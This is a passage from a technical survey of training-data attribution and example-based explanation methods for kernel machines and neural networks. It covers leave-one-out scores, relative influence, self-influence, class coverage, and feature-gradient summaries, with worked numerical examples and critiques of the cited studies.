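where k_i is column i of K. Writing K as (K + nλI) − nλI turns this posterior covariance into nλ [G k_x]_i. The second factor is therefore the posterior covariance between the training point and the test point, divided by nλ.

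Unlike a Gaussian similarity, this covariance can be negative, so an effect can differ in sign from the contribution. The label at 1 roughly fixes the function there. If the function is higher than expected at 0, it is probably falling as it passes 1 and is therefore likely to be lower than expected at 2.

The formula also shows when the contribution approximates the other score well. If a training point has no similarity to any other training point, the two scores are equal at every test point. They also converge as the penalty grows, because G then approaches a multiple of the identity matrix. In the example, the sign reversal at x = 2 disappears once nλ exceeds about 1.6. The gap is largest when the penalty is weak and the training point has many close neighbours, as with the near-duplicates discussed earlier.

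### Another exact composition

The kernel sum is not the only way to split a ridge prediction exactly. Since α = Gy, the output can also be written as

f(x) = Σ y_i [G k_x]_i

which gives each training label a multiplier. *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (2025) defines example attribution in this form, as weights on the training examples whose product with the labels, added up, equals the prediction. It obtains the weights by running a nearest-neighbour classifier on a network's internal representations.

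At x = 2 the three terms of the label sum are −0.075, 0.401 and −0.369, which add up to −0.042 apart from rounding. The point at 0 has a positive share of this output in the kernel sum and a negative share in the label sum, and both sums are arithmetically correct. Because G doesn't depend on the labels, we can use the label sum, but not the contributions, to calculate how changing a label would change the output without refitting. For example, changing the label at 0 from +1 to −1 would raise the output by −2 × (−0.075) = 0.150.

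The contributions divide the output among the terms of the fitted kernel machine. A different exact division can give a training point a contribution of the opposite sign, so an explanation of how a prediction "is composed" should specify which sum it refers to.

### Examples supplied in the context

*TICDA* (Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the same formula to tabular foundation models. These networks read a table of labelled rows and predict the label of another row, called the query, without changing their parameters. The labelled rows serve as training points, but they don't affect the parameters, so an influence function cannot measure their effect on the prediction.

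TICDA gets round this with a surrogate. It takes the network's internal representation m_i of every labelled row and fits a ridge regression from the representations to the labels. The influence of row i on query q is then

(m_qᵀ H⁻¹ m_i)(r_q · r_i)

where H = MᵀM + λI, M stacks the representations of the labelled rows, and r is the surrogate's residual, its output minus the label. The first bracket is exactly the second factor of the leave-one-out formula, [G k_x]_i, for a linear kernel on the representations. (The λ here takes the place of nλ.) The second bracket includes the query's own residual because TICDA explains the loss on the query instead of the output, and so it needs the query's label.

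The other difference is that TICDA uses the residual after fitting, while the exact formula uses the error when the row is left out. Dividing the fitted residual by 1 − h_i gives the left-out error, where the leverage h_i = m_iᵀ H⁻¹ m_i measures how strongly a row's label affects the surrogate's output at that row. In the three-point example, the leverages are about 0.60, 0.60 and 0.66, so the fitted residuals are too small by a factor of 2.5 to 3. With 4,096 rows and 512 features, the average leverage is below 0.125 and the correction usually matters little. Benihaddadene and colleagues also give the exact change in loss, which adds a second-order term.

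The effect of removing a training example isn't well defined until we specify what stays the same. TICDA and an earlier method, DETAIL, fit the same ridge regression, but DETAIL counts the whole penalty as part of each row's loss. Its score for a row therefore estimates the joint effect of removing the row and the penalty. The rank correlation between DETAIL's scores and actual leave-one-out effects, averaged over 38 datasets, was −0.06 on one network and −0.11 on another.

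TICDA's own correlations were 0.79 and 0.67, but these used each row's influence on itself. When the researchers instead used the average influence on a set of queries, the correlation on the second network, TabICL, fell to 0.33. None of these correlations measures how well the score ranks the rows for one query, which is what a user trying to understand a single prediction would need to know.

Some of the remaining error comes from treating the representations as fixed. The network computes each row's representation from the whole table, so removing one row changes the representations of all the others. In TabICL, the typical change was about 3 per cent of a representation's length with 512 rows and 0.5 per cent with 4,096. The change was 1.6 to 1.8 times as large when the removed row had a wrong label, so the approximation is less accurate for the rows a user is most likely to be looking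 for.

### How to read inhibitory points

An inhibitory point can be a good training example. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a typical case of a negative score, in which the model treats a training example as similar to the test example but the two have different labels. In 2018, Yeh and colleagues found such examples for a photograph of a rhinoceros, including training images of similar-looking elephants and zebras. A classifier needs these images to tell the classes apart.

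The antelope case described earlier is different because the labels themselves looked doubtful. Some images labelled zebra or elephant also showed antelopes. The network misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among the most inhibitory for the antelope class. Yeh and colleagues conclude that such labels taught the network to suppress the antelope class when small antelopes appear with other large animals. They suggest allowing several labels per image or removing the confusing ones.

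The network also misclassified one of the four training images as a deer, so they predicted that most of its errors on the training antelopes would be of this kind. When they checked, it had misclassified 8 of the 863 training antelopes, 6 of them as deer.

The case shows that a person can use the scores to find a plausible fault in the data within a few minutes. It doesn't establish that the fault caused the errors, because Yeh and colleagues report no test in which they relabelled or removed the four images and retrained the network. The check on the training antelopes confirms that the network tends to confuse antelopes with deer, which the test errors had already suggested. But a cause unrelated to the fault, such as the resemblance between the two animals, would produce the same pattern.

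An image that lowers the antelope output also needn't favour deer. Suppose an image labelled elephant has weights of −0.6 for antelope and −0.5 for deer, and a similarity of 0.9 to the test image. It lowers the antelope output by 0.54 and the deer output by 0.45, so the difference between them changes by only 0.09. The choice between the two classes depends on that difference, as with the cat and dog outputs earlier.

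The weights in this case came from the refitted last layer, which is trained on the network's outputs rather than the labels. The scores could therefore identify the four images, but people who looked at the images suggested that wrong labels were responsible.

The most useful missing comparison is with the 166 antelopes that the network classified correctly. If the same four images are also the top inhibitory points for those antelopes, they can't explain why the network misclassified the other 12.

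### Support by contrast

*AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) makes inhibitory points easier to interpret by sorting influential examples into four groups. The groups depend on whether an example supports or opposes the prediction, as measured by influence functions, and whether its label matches that of the case being explained. An example that supports the prediction but has a different label "supports by contrast", because it helps to show where the boundary between the classes lies.

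For a two-class kernel machine with a Gaussian kernel and logistic loss, this group is always empty when the score is the contribution, because each contribution has the same sign as its training point's label. The group can have members when the score is the leave-one-out effect. For example, the ridge model predicts the negative class at x = 2, and including the positive point at 0 in training makes the output there more negative. That point's contribution opposes the prediction, but its leave-one-out effect supports it, so the leave-one-out score places the point in this group.

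In one example from Nematov and colleagues, a classifier mistook a picture of a fish for a dog. All the supporting pictures of dogs had people in them, and so did the opposing pictures of fish. They inferred that the classifier associated people with dogs, and then found people in other misclassified pictures of fish. As with the antelopes, the list of examples led to a hypothesis that a person could investigate. A stronger check would have compared the error rates for fish pictures with and without people.

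### When the weight decides the list

The same four images may recur for all 12 antelopes simply because the training points' weights vary much more than their similarities. For example, if the training points' similarities to every test point in a class lie between 0.90 and 0.95, while their weights range from 0.1 to 2, a training point with a weight of 2 scores at least 1.80. One with a weight of 1.8 scores at most 1.71, so the first always ranks higher. Two training points can change places only if their weights differ by less than about 6 per cent, so every test point in the class gets nearly the same list in nearly the same order.

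Last-layer features often produce this situation, because a well-trained network gives similar features to the inputs it assigns to the same class. Sui and colleagues found the same top three training images for all four of their test images. They confirmed the cause on a two-class task with horses and cars, where each training point's rank in the explanation correlated strongly with the part of its score that doesn't involve the test point. They say the result explains the class more than the individual case.

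The scores are still correct as contributions. If the same few training points supply the largest terms for every test point in a class, a correct list of the largest terms has to repeat them. The complaint is that the user learns nothing from the list about this test point in particular. A user who sees only one list can't notice the problem, but would see it at once by comparing that list with those for two or three other test points in the same class.

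### Relative influence

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, found the same problem with influence functions. The top-ranked examples were often mislabelled or unusual, and the same ones came up for many unrelated test points. They instead rank training examples by how much each would change the loss on the test point if every example were allowed to change the model as a whole by the same small amount.

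In the notation used for influence functions, let g_i be the gradient of the loss at training point i and H the Hessian. Giving the point an extra weight ε moves the parameters by −ε H⁻¹g_i and changes the test loss by an amount proportional to ε I_i, where I_i is the point's ordinary influence. If the parameters may move by at most δ, then ε can be at most δ / ‖H⁻¹g_i‖. The largest possible effect on the test loss is therefore proportional to

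|I_i| / ‖H⁻¹g_i‖

Relative influence is a training point's influence divided by how far the point moves the parameters. Suppose one training point has an influence of 6 and moves the parameters by 30, while another has an influence of 4 and moves them by 5. The second ranks lower by influence but higher by relative influence (0.8 compared with 0.2).

A second version limits the expected change in the model's losses instead of its parameters, and divides the score by the square root of the training point's influence on itself. Both versions amount to a cosine, so for a model with one output they keep the sign of the training-point weight and discard its size, as the cosine between loss gradients does. The same division applied to the contributions of a Gaussian kernel machine would leave only the similarity with a plus or minus sign, giving a list of nearest neighbours marked by class.

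Barshan and colleagues compared the methods on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, taking the five most helpful training examples for each image. Without repetition, these would include up to 50,000 different examples. The last two columns come from a separate test on handwritten digits, in which they removed the top example for each of 100 test images and retrained a logistic regression.

| Method | Different examples in the top five (CIFAR-10) | Mean probability of their true class (CIFAR-10) | Rise in test loss after removal (digits) | Movement of parameters after removal (digits) |
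|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 4,869 | 0.51 | 0.0106 | 0.039 |
| Relative influence, parameters limited | 26,381 | 0.91 | 0.0084 | 0.004 |
| Relative influence, losses limited | 26,550 | 0.92 | 0.0086 | 0.004 |
| Nearest neighbour | not reported | not reported | 0.0048 | 0.003 |

Relative influence clearly gives more varied lists and more typical examples than ordinary influence. Its top examples had about four fifths of the effect on the test loss and moved the parameters only a tenth as far. The difference in test loss between the two could be due to chance, since the standard errors are 0.0023 to 0.0028. Nearest neighbours had a smaller effect, so the method does more than find similar images.

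In another experiment, a network classified the surname Vasyukov as Russian. Influence functions returned Russian names that the network had mistaken for Japanese, such as Nasikan and Jugai. Relative influence returned Gasyukov, Haryukov and other names with the same ending.

### Why an atypical point may belong on the list

We can't conclude that the second list of names influenced the prediction more just because it looks like a better explanation. In the retraining test, the examples that influence functions chose affected the test loss at least as much as the ones that replaced them. An unusual training point can have a real effect on many predictions at once, and a method that removes it from the list for that reason loses some accuracy about influence to make the list more relevant to the case.

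Nematov and colleagues tested what can be lost in this exchange. They planted a labelling rule, with some exceptions, in the training data of a spam filter. In one version, they added 110 French messages and labelled 88 as spam and 22 as legitimate. For a French test message, a good explanation should list French spam among the supporting examples and legitimate French messages among the opposing ones. The table gives the share of listed examples that fit the expected pattern, as a range over three such rules.

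| Method | Examples that follow the rule | Examples that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.52 to 0.93 | 0.74 to 0.91 |
| Relative influence | 0.22 to 0.59 | 0.10 to 0.25 |
| TracIn | 0.22 to 0.37 | 0.30 to 0.38 |
| AIDE | 0.88 to 0.99 | 0.80 to 0.90 |

Relative influence missed most of the exceptions. These messages have a high loss because they contradict the rule, and dividing their scores by their overall effect moves them down the list. A user would have seen little sign that the training data were inconsistent about French.

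AIDE keeps a high-loss example if it resembles the test case. It first discards examples without unusually strong influence, then picks a set that scores well on a weighted sum of influence and similarity, with a bonus for variety. In these experiments, similarity had four times the weight of influence. This weighting favours AIDE in this test, because a search for similar messages would also tend to return French messages for a French test message. Nematov and colleagues didn't include a nearest-neighbour baseline, so the table is better evidence against relative influence than for AIDE.

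Barshan and colleagues accept that neither kind of list is better for every purpose, and that a data scientist with suspect data may want both. Both are easy to offer because the score is the product of weight and similarity, and the two factors can be shown side by side. A training point with a large weight and average similarity probably appears on every prediction's list, while one with an average weight and high similarity is specific to the prediction being explained.

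### A test on language models

In *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) asked whether a user can learn much about one output from a short list of influential examples. They fine-tuned three language models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and explained 1,000 outputs using about 86,600 training examples. Two of their ranking methods used gradients, and a third counted shared words.

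The measure approximates the test case's loss gradient with a weighted average of the listed examples' gradients. The score compares the squared length of the test gradient with the squared error of this approximation, in decibels. A score of 0 means the approximation is no better than a vector of zeros.

| Ten examples chosen by | First gradient method | Second gradient method | Shared words |
|---|---|---|---|
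| Largest score | −22.9 | −22.3 | +22.2 |
| Smallest score | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| Chance | −2.6 | −2.6 | −2.6 |

The most influential examples did far worse than ten chosen at random, and the least influential did better. The authors take this as a sign that examples with strong influence across the model are often irrelevant to the case being predicted.

However, the low scores come partly from how the measure is defined. The coefficients of the average can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the method can't shrink a long gradient. Suppose the test gradient is (1, 0) and the only listed example has the gradient (10, 0). The two point in the same direction, but the example's coefficient has to be 1, so the squared error is 81 and the score is −19. An example with a gradient near zero scores about 0 wherever it points. The low scores therefore show that the top-ranked examples have large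 gradients, the same domination by the weight that Sui and colleagues observed. They don't show whether those gradients also point in irrelevant directions.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Schoenegger and Roth trained each model for one more step on the listed examples and measured whether the original output became more likely than after a step on random examples. For lists with low scores, the difference centred on zero, so these lists supported the output no more, on average, than random examples did, at least over one small step. Among lists that scored above 0, higher scores went with larger gains, with a rank correlation of 0.58.

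Part of the problem is that the highest-ranked examples often resemble one another. Picking a more representative set from the top 100 improved the scores of both gradient methods, but they remained below the random baseline.

### What users make of the examples

None of these measurements shows whether a person understands a prediction better after seeing the list. Schoenegger and Roth leave that question to user studies, as do Barshan and colleagues.

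Nematov and colleagues ran a study with 33 volunteers, 16 of whom had advanced or expert knowledge of machine learning. The participants saw explanations of a correct, a wrong and an ambiguous prediction. For the correct prediction, 88 per cent of the more expert group and 87 per cent of the others agreed that the explanation helped them understand the prediction. For the wrong prediction, the figures were 88 and 67 per cent. All participants agreed that the contrast between groups of examples was useful.

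These are opinions about a single method. The researchers deliberately left out other methods because participants might have guessed which answer the researchers wanted. Without a comparison, though, we can't tell whether the same people would have been just as pleased with a list of nearest neighbours. The study also didn't check whether participants had understood correctly. Nematov and colleagues mention the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people overestimate how well they understand a complex system. Crabbé and colleagues cite a study of 10 clinicians, also a small sample, in support of their own example-based method.

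Wider research on example-based explanations gives a reason for caution about approval ratings. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that users found such explanations persuasive and often relied more on a system's predictions after seeing them, even when the predictions were wrong. Relative influence is designed to produce an orderly list of typical, similar-looking cases, which may be the most persuasive kind of example-based explanation.

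The choice of examples can also have the opposite effect on users. *Comparables XAI* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which people who saw examples the system had predicted incorrectly began to compare the cases for themselves, and overrode both the system's prediction and their own first impression. Ordinary influence functions often return misclassified training examples, so they might have a similar effect, but the study didn't test them.

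*Comparables XAI* shows users a series of adjustments that lead from an example to the case being predicted, and reports that they gained a more accurate understanding. It argues that most user research treats examples as something to take in at a glance. Users could also examine a contribution score step by step, since they can see the weight, the similarity and their product for each training point. To test whether this helps, researchers could ask users to predict how the output changes when a listed point is removed, and compare their answers with the output of a model refitted without that point.

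## What the scores say about a whole model

Each kernel score is for one training point and one test point. Describing a whole model requires a single number for each training point. The simplest choice is the size of the point's weight. Other options are the average of its contributions over many test points and its self-influence, which is its effect on the prediction at its own location. The same training points can rank differently under these measures.

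### Averaging contributions

Over T test points, the average contribution of training point i is

(1/T) Σ_t α_i k(x_i, x_t) = α_i × (average similarity of x_i to the test points)

Ranking training points by their average score over the test points corrects the main fault of ranking by weight, because a heavily weighted point far from every test point has an average similarity near zero. The average scores add up over the training set to the model's average output. Computing them doesn't require labels for the test points, so a developer can use the cases the model receives in use.

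A training point's positive and negative contributions can cancel when averaged over the test points, however. The average similarity between x_i and the test points is ⟨φ(x_i), φ̄⟩, where φ̄ is the test points' mean feature vector. If the features are centred so that φ̄ = 0, every training point has an average contribution of zero. With the linear kernel, for example, a training point at 2 with a weight of 1 contributes −2 to a test point at −1 and +2 to one at +1. Averaging the absolute values instead gives 2, but these averages no longer add up to anything the model outputs.

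### What self-influence detects

Self-influence has several definitions. The simplest is a training point's contribution to the model's output at that point, α_i k(x_i, x_i). With a Gaussian kernel, this equals the weight α_i, because every input has a similarity of 1 to itself.

A second definition removes the point, refits the model and records the change at the point's own location. For kernel ridge regression with nλ held fixed, the leave-one-out formula gives

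f(x_i) − f_(−i)(x_i) = h_i × (y_i − f_(−i)(x_i))

The first factor is the point's leverage and the second is its left-out error. Self-influence in this sense is large when a model trained on the other points predicts the label badly and adding the point moves the prediction much closer to the label.

A third definition, which Pruthi and colleagues used to find wrong labels, multiplies the square of a point's loss slope by the point's similarity to itself, giving s_i² k(x_i, x_i).

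The six-point ridge example shows how far these measures can disagree. Five points labelled +1 share a location with one labelled −1, which we now assume is mislabelled. We add a seventh point, correctly labelled +1, so far away that its similarity to the others is almost zero. Of 100 test points, 95 lie at the shared location and 5 at the seventh point's location. The table gives the size of each quantity with nλ = 0.5.

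| Measure | One of the five agreeing points | Mislabelled point | Isolated point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.77 | 3.23 | 0.67 |
| Contribution, average over test points | 0.73 | 3.07 | 0.03 |
| Removal effect, average over test points | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Removal effect on its own output | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Squared slope times self-similarity | 0.15 | 2.61 | 0.11 |

Four of the five measures rank the mislabelled point first. Removal-based self-influence ranks the isolated point first, because the model's output there falls from 0.67 to 0 when the point is removed. The mislabelled point has less effect on its own output because five neighbours also influence the output there. The weight or the squared slope would work better here for finding wrong labels, and the removal effect would work better for finding rare cases with only one training example.

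The difference shrinks in a model flexible enough to fit every label. If the inputs are all distinct and the penalty is close to zero, every leverage is close to 1. The removal effect is then close to the left-out error, which is about 2 for a point labelled −1 among neighbours that predict +1, and 1 for an isolated point labelled +1. This kind of self-influence can therefore find both memorised mistakes and rare cases, but a high value doesn't distinguish between them.

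Self-influence can also be computed for networks trained without labels. Zarvandi and colleagues cite Harilal and colleagues (2024), who compute it across the training set, and contrast this with their own scores, which explain test points. A developer can use a ranking by self-influence to choose which training images to inspect, but not to find out which test images they affect.

### Rescaling the kernel

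Ranking by weight has a more basic problem. Write φ_i for the feature vector of training point i and φ_t for that of the test point. The contribution splits into

α_i ⟨φ_i, φ_t⟩ = (α_i ‖φ_i‖) · cos(φ_i, φ_t) · ‖φ_t‖

The last factor is the same for every training point, so dropping it does not change their ranking for this test point. The remaining score is still a weight times a similarity, but the similarity is now the cosine and the weight is α_i ‖φ_i‖.

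Suppose two training points have weights of 2 and 1, and feature vectors of lengths 1 and 3. The first ranks higher by weight. After normalisation the weights are 2 and 3, so the second ranks higher. Normalisation doesn't change the fitted model, so for a test point of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5 to both, the contributions are 1 and 1.5 before and after.

Normalisation is one case of a more general rescaling. For any positive function c, the function c(x) k(x, z) c(z) is also a kernel. With this kernel, dividing each weight α_i by c(x_i) multiplies every contribution at a test point x by c(x), and dividing the sum by c(x) recovers the original output. Choosing c(x_i) = |α_i| at the training points with nonzero weights gives each of them a weight of 1 or −1. Other choices of c can produce any global ranking of these points without changing their ranking at any test point.

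The normalised weight |α_i| √k(x_i, x_i) stays the same under every such rescaling, because the changes in the weight and the point's self-similarity cancel. The average size of a contribution, measured in units of the model's output, also stays the same.

In a kernel machine fitted to labels with the usual penalty, a training point's original weight is proportional to the slope of the loss at that point. This slope depends on the model's output and not on how the kernel is written, so a large weight still identifies a point that the model fits badly. But the rescaling argument counts against treating the weight as a measure of the point's importance to the model.

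The two rankings are the same with a Gaussian kernel because every feature vector has length 1. The lengths can vary a lot with last-layer features or a tangent kernel, so the choice of ranking matters.

### Class coverage

KREPES, the method for representations learned without labels, gives each landmark a weight equal to the distance its coefficients move during fitting. Zarvandi and colleagues use these weights to calculate class coverage, a measure of the whole representation. They rank the landmarks by weight and count down from the top until every class has appeared. The minimum is the number of classes, which is ten for CIFAR-10.

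| Training objective | Landmarks needed to cover ten classes | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 12 | 91.2 |
| VICReg | 18 | 91.0 |
| BYOL | 26 | 90.6 |
| SimCLR | 27 | 90.4 |
| Spectral contrastive | 81 | 89.8 |

The five objectives rank in the same order in both columns, and Zarvandi and colleagues conclude that better coverage goes with higher accuracy. Two unrelated rankings of five objectives would match one time in 120. But the accuracies span only 1.4 percentage points, and the table has one result per objective, so a second training run could change the order.

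If the landmarks divide evenly among ten classes, a random order needs about 29 of them on average to cover every class. BYOL and SimCLR need close to that number. A random order would cover the classes as quickly as Barlow Twins less than 1 per cent of the time, and as slowly as spectral contrastive learning only about 0.2 per cent of the time. The weights of these two models therefore probably carry information about classes, but in opposite directions.

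The count is sensitive to a single class. If nine classes appear among the first ten landmarks and the tenth class first appears at position 81, the coverage is 81. The measure also needs class labels, so a developer with no labelled data can't compute it.

Mukherjee and colleagues, who developed CAIRN to measure how reliable these rankings are, found that coverage depends heavily on how the landmarks are chosen. With k-means++, which favours points far apart, coverage on the Adult census data ranged from 2 to 21 while the kernel error stayed the same. This error is the share of the training points' total self-similarity that the landmarks fail to reproduce. Four selection methods had nearly equal errors (0.51 to 0.65 per cent on MNIST and 1.98 to 2.07 per cent on Adult), but their coverage differed widely. The rank correlation between error and coverage was at most 0.26 in magnitude and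 not statistically significant.

Suppose one class accounts for 1 per cent of the total self-similarity, and the landmarks reproduce every point outside that class exactly. The error is then at most 1 per cent, even if no landmark belongs to that class. Taking more landmarks from the ranking can't cover a class that the pool doesn't contain.

CAIRN's preferred selection method, pivoted Cholesky, repeatedly picks the training point with the largest unexplained self-similarity. It tends to pick from a neglected class once that class's points have the most unexplained self-similarity, though nothing guarantees this. The table compares its coverage with that of two other methods.

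| Dataset and objective | Random | k-means++ | Pivoted Cholesky |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Barlow Twins | 130 | 67 | 67 |
| MNIST, SimCLR | 131 | 50 | 37 |
| MNIST, VICReg | 55 | 78 | 65 |
| Adult, Barlow Twins | 5 | 17 | 3 |
| Adult, SimCLR | 9 | 15 | 2 |
| Adult, VICReg | 3 | 2 | 2 |

In its worst setting, pivoted Cholesky needed 1.55 times as many landmarks as the best of the six methods tested, compared with 8.5 times for k-means++. The Adult results are weaker evidence for the selection rule than they look, because it ran there on a simplified kernel that could supply only 96 useful choices, and a separate rule filled most of the pool of 2,000.

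These results weaken the link between coverage and quality. Mukherjee and colleagues report comparable accuracy for pivoted Cholesky and k-means++, but coverage on Adult with the same SimCLR network is 15 with one method and 2 with the other. Anyone who compares two networks by coverage should at least use the same landmarks for both, and should also rank by normalised weights, because self-similarity under the tangent kernel varies between inputs.

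### Spectral entropy

Zarvandi and colleagues propose another measure that needs no labels. Self-supervised training sometimes collapses a representation onto a few directions, so that most of its coordinates become redundant. To detect this, they take the eigenvalues of AᵀA, where A is the table of landmark coefficients, and use normalised entropy to measure how evenly the total is spread among them. In two dimensions, the entropy is 1 when the eigenvalues are equal and 0.47 when they split the total 90 to 10.

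In an experiment with Barlow Twins on MNIST that varied the strength of one term in the objective, the setting with the highest entropy also had the highest accuracy. A developer could use entropy to choose a setting without labels, although one dataset and one objective are weak evidence for a general rule.

This measure has the same rescaling problem. For example, two landmarks with coefficients (1, 0) and (0, 1) have an entropy of 1. If their feature vectors are at right angles and have lengths 10 and 1, their representations are (100, 0) and (0, 1). The representation is almost collapsed, but you can't see this from the coefficients alone. Computing the entropy from the representations would avoid this problem.

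### The feature alignment gap

The third measure, the feature alignment gap, is meant to show which input features the representation preserves. For a feature such as age, KREPES defines the agreement between a test point and a landmark as 1 minus the ratio of the difference in their values to the feature's range in the dataset. It multiplies each agreement by the size of the landmark's score and sums the products over the top five landmarks. It then subtracts the same sum for randomly chosen landmarks and averages the result over test points. A positive gap is supposed to mean that the representation preserves the feature.

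The printed formula multiplies each landmark's agreement by its score, then subtracts the sum for random landmarks from the sum for top landmarks. Top landmarks have larger scores by definition, so the gap can be positive even when their agreement is no better. Suppose each of the top five has a score of 1, each of five random landmarks has a score of 0.1, and the agreement is 0.5 for all ten. The sums are 2.5 and 0.25, so the gap is 2.25. If agreement is instead 0.3 for the top five and 0.8 for the random five, the gap is still 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1.

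Dividing each sum by its total score would fix this, making the gap 0 in the first case and −0.5 in the second. The paper's appendices don't include this step.

Without normalisation, the formula favours features that hardly vary. If only one forest plot in 1,000 has a certain soil type, almost any two plots agree on that feature, so its gap should be among the largest. Yet Zarvandi and colleagues report that rare soil types are suppressed in the Covertype data, while wilderness area and elevation dominate. This is hard to reconcile with the printed formula and suggests that the computation behind their chart did include some normalisation.

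On the Adult data, gender and relationship had much larger gaps than education or occupation. Zarvandi and colleagues conclude that the representation relies on demographic proxies for income. Even if properly normalised, the gap for gender would show only that the highest-scoring landmarks tend to share the test person's gender, because the measure doesn't include income. To find out whether this tendency affects income predictions, one could train an income classifier on the representation and compare its errors for men and women.

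Correlated features also make the scores harder to interpret. The relationship column includes categories such as husband and wife, so a representation that grouped people by relationship would also group them by gender. The narrow confidence intervals, based on 200,000 test cases, don't resolve this ambiguity, and they don't account for the uncertainty from choosing different landmarks or a different random output for the kernel.

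### The FairFace audit

Zarvandi and colleagues also describe a whole model by counting results from single cases. They use FairFace, a collection of about 108,000 face photographs labeled by race. For each test face, they find the landmark with the highest score, then tabulate the landmark's race against the test face's race.

For Black faces, the top landmark was another Black face 77 per cent of the time. For Indian faces, it was another Indian face only 30 per cent of the time, a Middle Eastern face 23 per cent and a Latino or Hispanic face 22 per cent. The top landmark was East Asian for 33 per cent of Southeast Asian faces and White for 31 per cent of Middle Eastern faces.

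This table is more informative than a single average because it keeps the groups separate. If the test set held equal numbers of Black and Indian faces, the combined rate of same-group landmarks would be 53.5 per cent, which describes neither group. The method also uses only the ranking for each face, so it needs no assumption about the kernel's scale.

Zarvandi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training objective, which they say groups people by spurious visual cues. The counts alone can't establish this. If the pool held few Indian landmarks, Indian faces would often have a top landmark from another group regardless of what the network had learned. A few landmarks with very large weights could also come first for many faces, as happened with the misclassified antelopes. Dividing the counts by each group's share of the landmarks would test the first explanation, and a matching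 table of nearest neighbours would help separate the effect of the weights from the effect of similarity.

### Reading a kernel model through its features

Training points aren't the only route to a global explanation. Two papers from 2025 explain kernel models through their input features instead.

Beaglehole and colleagues use the average gradient outer product:

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x_i) ∇f(x_i)ᵀ

Here ∇f(x_i) lists the slope of the output with respect to each feature at training point i. Each diagonal entry of M is the average squared slope for one feature. Squaring keeps positive and negative slopes from cancelling. For f(x) = x² on inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average slope is zero but the average squared slope is 4/3. The leading eigenvectors of M show which features act together, and whether they change the output in the same direction or in opposite directions.

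The xRFM method also uses M during training. It fits a kernel machine, computes M, rescales the inputs so that the important directions count for more, and refits. It first splits large datasets into groups, called leaves, of at most about 60,000 examples, and fits a separate kernel machine in each. It splits the data along the leading eigenvector of M, the direction that matters most for prediction.

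In an artificial example, the output depends on features 1, 3 and 5 when feature 0 is positive, and on features 9, 11 and 13 otherwise. A single kernel machine marks all seven features as relevant. xRFM splits on feature 0 and finds the right three features on each side.

Feature effects also varied between leaves in data on New York taxi tips. The pickup location was important in one leaf and less so in another. In two leaves, the fare code and a transit tax had neutral or reinforcing effects on the predicted tip, while in a third they had opposite effects. Averaging M over all the leaves would have obscured this difference.

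Longitude was the most important feature for California house prices. Beaglehole and colleagues note that this fits the idea that houses near the coast are more expensive. That explanation is plausible, but matching what people already believe doesn't test the method. They leave open how the method compares with Shapley values and other established measures of feature importance.

This reading also depends on the units of each feature. Measuring a distance in kilometres instead of metres multiplies its slope by 1,000 and its diagonal entry by a million. Features need a common scale before anyone can rank them, much as training points need normalised feature vectors.

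The second approach is to find ordinary regression coefficients. In *Interpretable Kernels*, Groenen and Greenacre (2025) rewrite a kernel model's outputs as Xγ, where X is the table of training inputs and γ has one coefficient per feature. If there are at least as many features as training points and X has full rank, Xγ matches the kernel model's outputs exactly on the training data.

A linear formula with at least as many free coefficients as outputs can reproduce any list of numbers, including random ones, so the exact match doesn't show that the model is linear or that the coefficients describe its behaviour on other inputs. For new inputs, the kernel model's predictions are generally not linear in the features, and the linear formula only approximates them. In a test on 179 apples with 255 features, the two had identical training errors, but the kernel model usually predicted the sugar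 content of new apples more accurately.

With fewer features than training points, the match is approximate even on the training data. In that case, Groenen and Greenacre replace the Gram matrix K with its projection K̂ onto the space that the features span, and report ‖K̂‖²/‖K‖² as the share of the kernel that the features account for. They tested this on data from 975 people, 662 of whom had Crohn's disease, using the proportions of 48 kinds of gut bacteria. The figures are medians over 100 random splits of the data.

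| Model | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.169 | 0.206 |
| Kernel model | 0.029 | 0.163 |
| Linear approximation to the kernel model | 0.173 | 0.200 |

The approximation accounted for about three quarters of the kernel but kept little of the kernel model's advantage over logistic regression. The kernel model's error rate was 4.3 percentage points lower than that of logistic regression, while the approximation's was only 0.6 points lower. The approximation's coefficients looked like shrunken versions of the logistic ones, though they varied less from one split to the next. They are a reasonable guide to which bacteria are associated with the disease, but not to what the kernel model learned beyond a linear trend.

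Slope summaries and influence scores give different information about the same model. For f(x) = x² on inputs at −1, 0 and 1, the best-fitting line has a slope of zero, which suggests that x is irrelevant. The average squared slope is 8/3, which shows that x matters but not in which direction. Neither number identifies a mislabelled training point, and a list of influential training points doesn't show that the model has learned a parabola.

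### The dispute over global and local explanations

Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), argues that people should be able to inspect the model itself. Her best argument is that an explanation added afterwards either always agrees with the black box, in which case it could replace the black box, or is wrong in some cases, and the user may not know which ones.

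Groenen and Greenacre place their method among Rudin's "inherently interpretable" models. A clinic that uses their linear approximation for Crohn's disease to make predictions can inspect its model, which has an error of 0.200. If the clinic predicts with the kernel model instead, the error falls to 0.163, but the linear formula is then only an approximate explanation of the model in use. The same objection applies to the surrogates that produce scores for neural networks.

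The contributions of an actual kernel machine do not, because they are the terms of the model. But a sum with 50,000 terms can be too long for anyone to understand, even when every term can be inspected. Rudin prefers models that are short enough to read, and she disputes that they must be less accurate. The Crohn data give some support to both sides. The kernel model was the most accurate in all 100 splits, but Greenacre's earlier logistic regression, which used only 14 of the 48 bacteria, had a test error of 0.214 on one split, close to the median for all 48.

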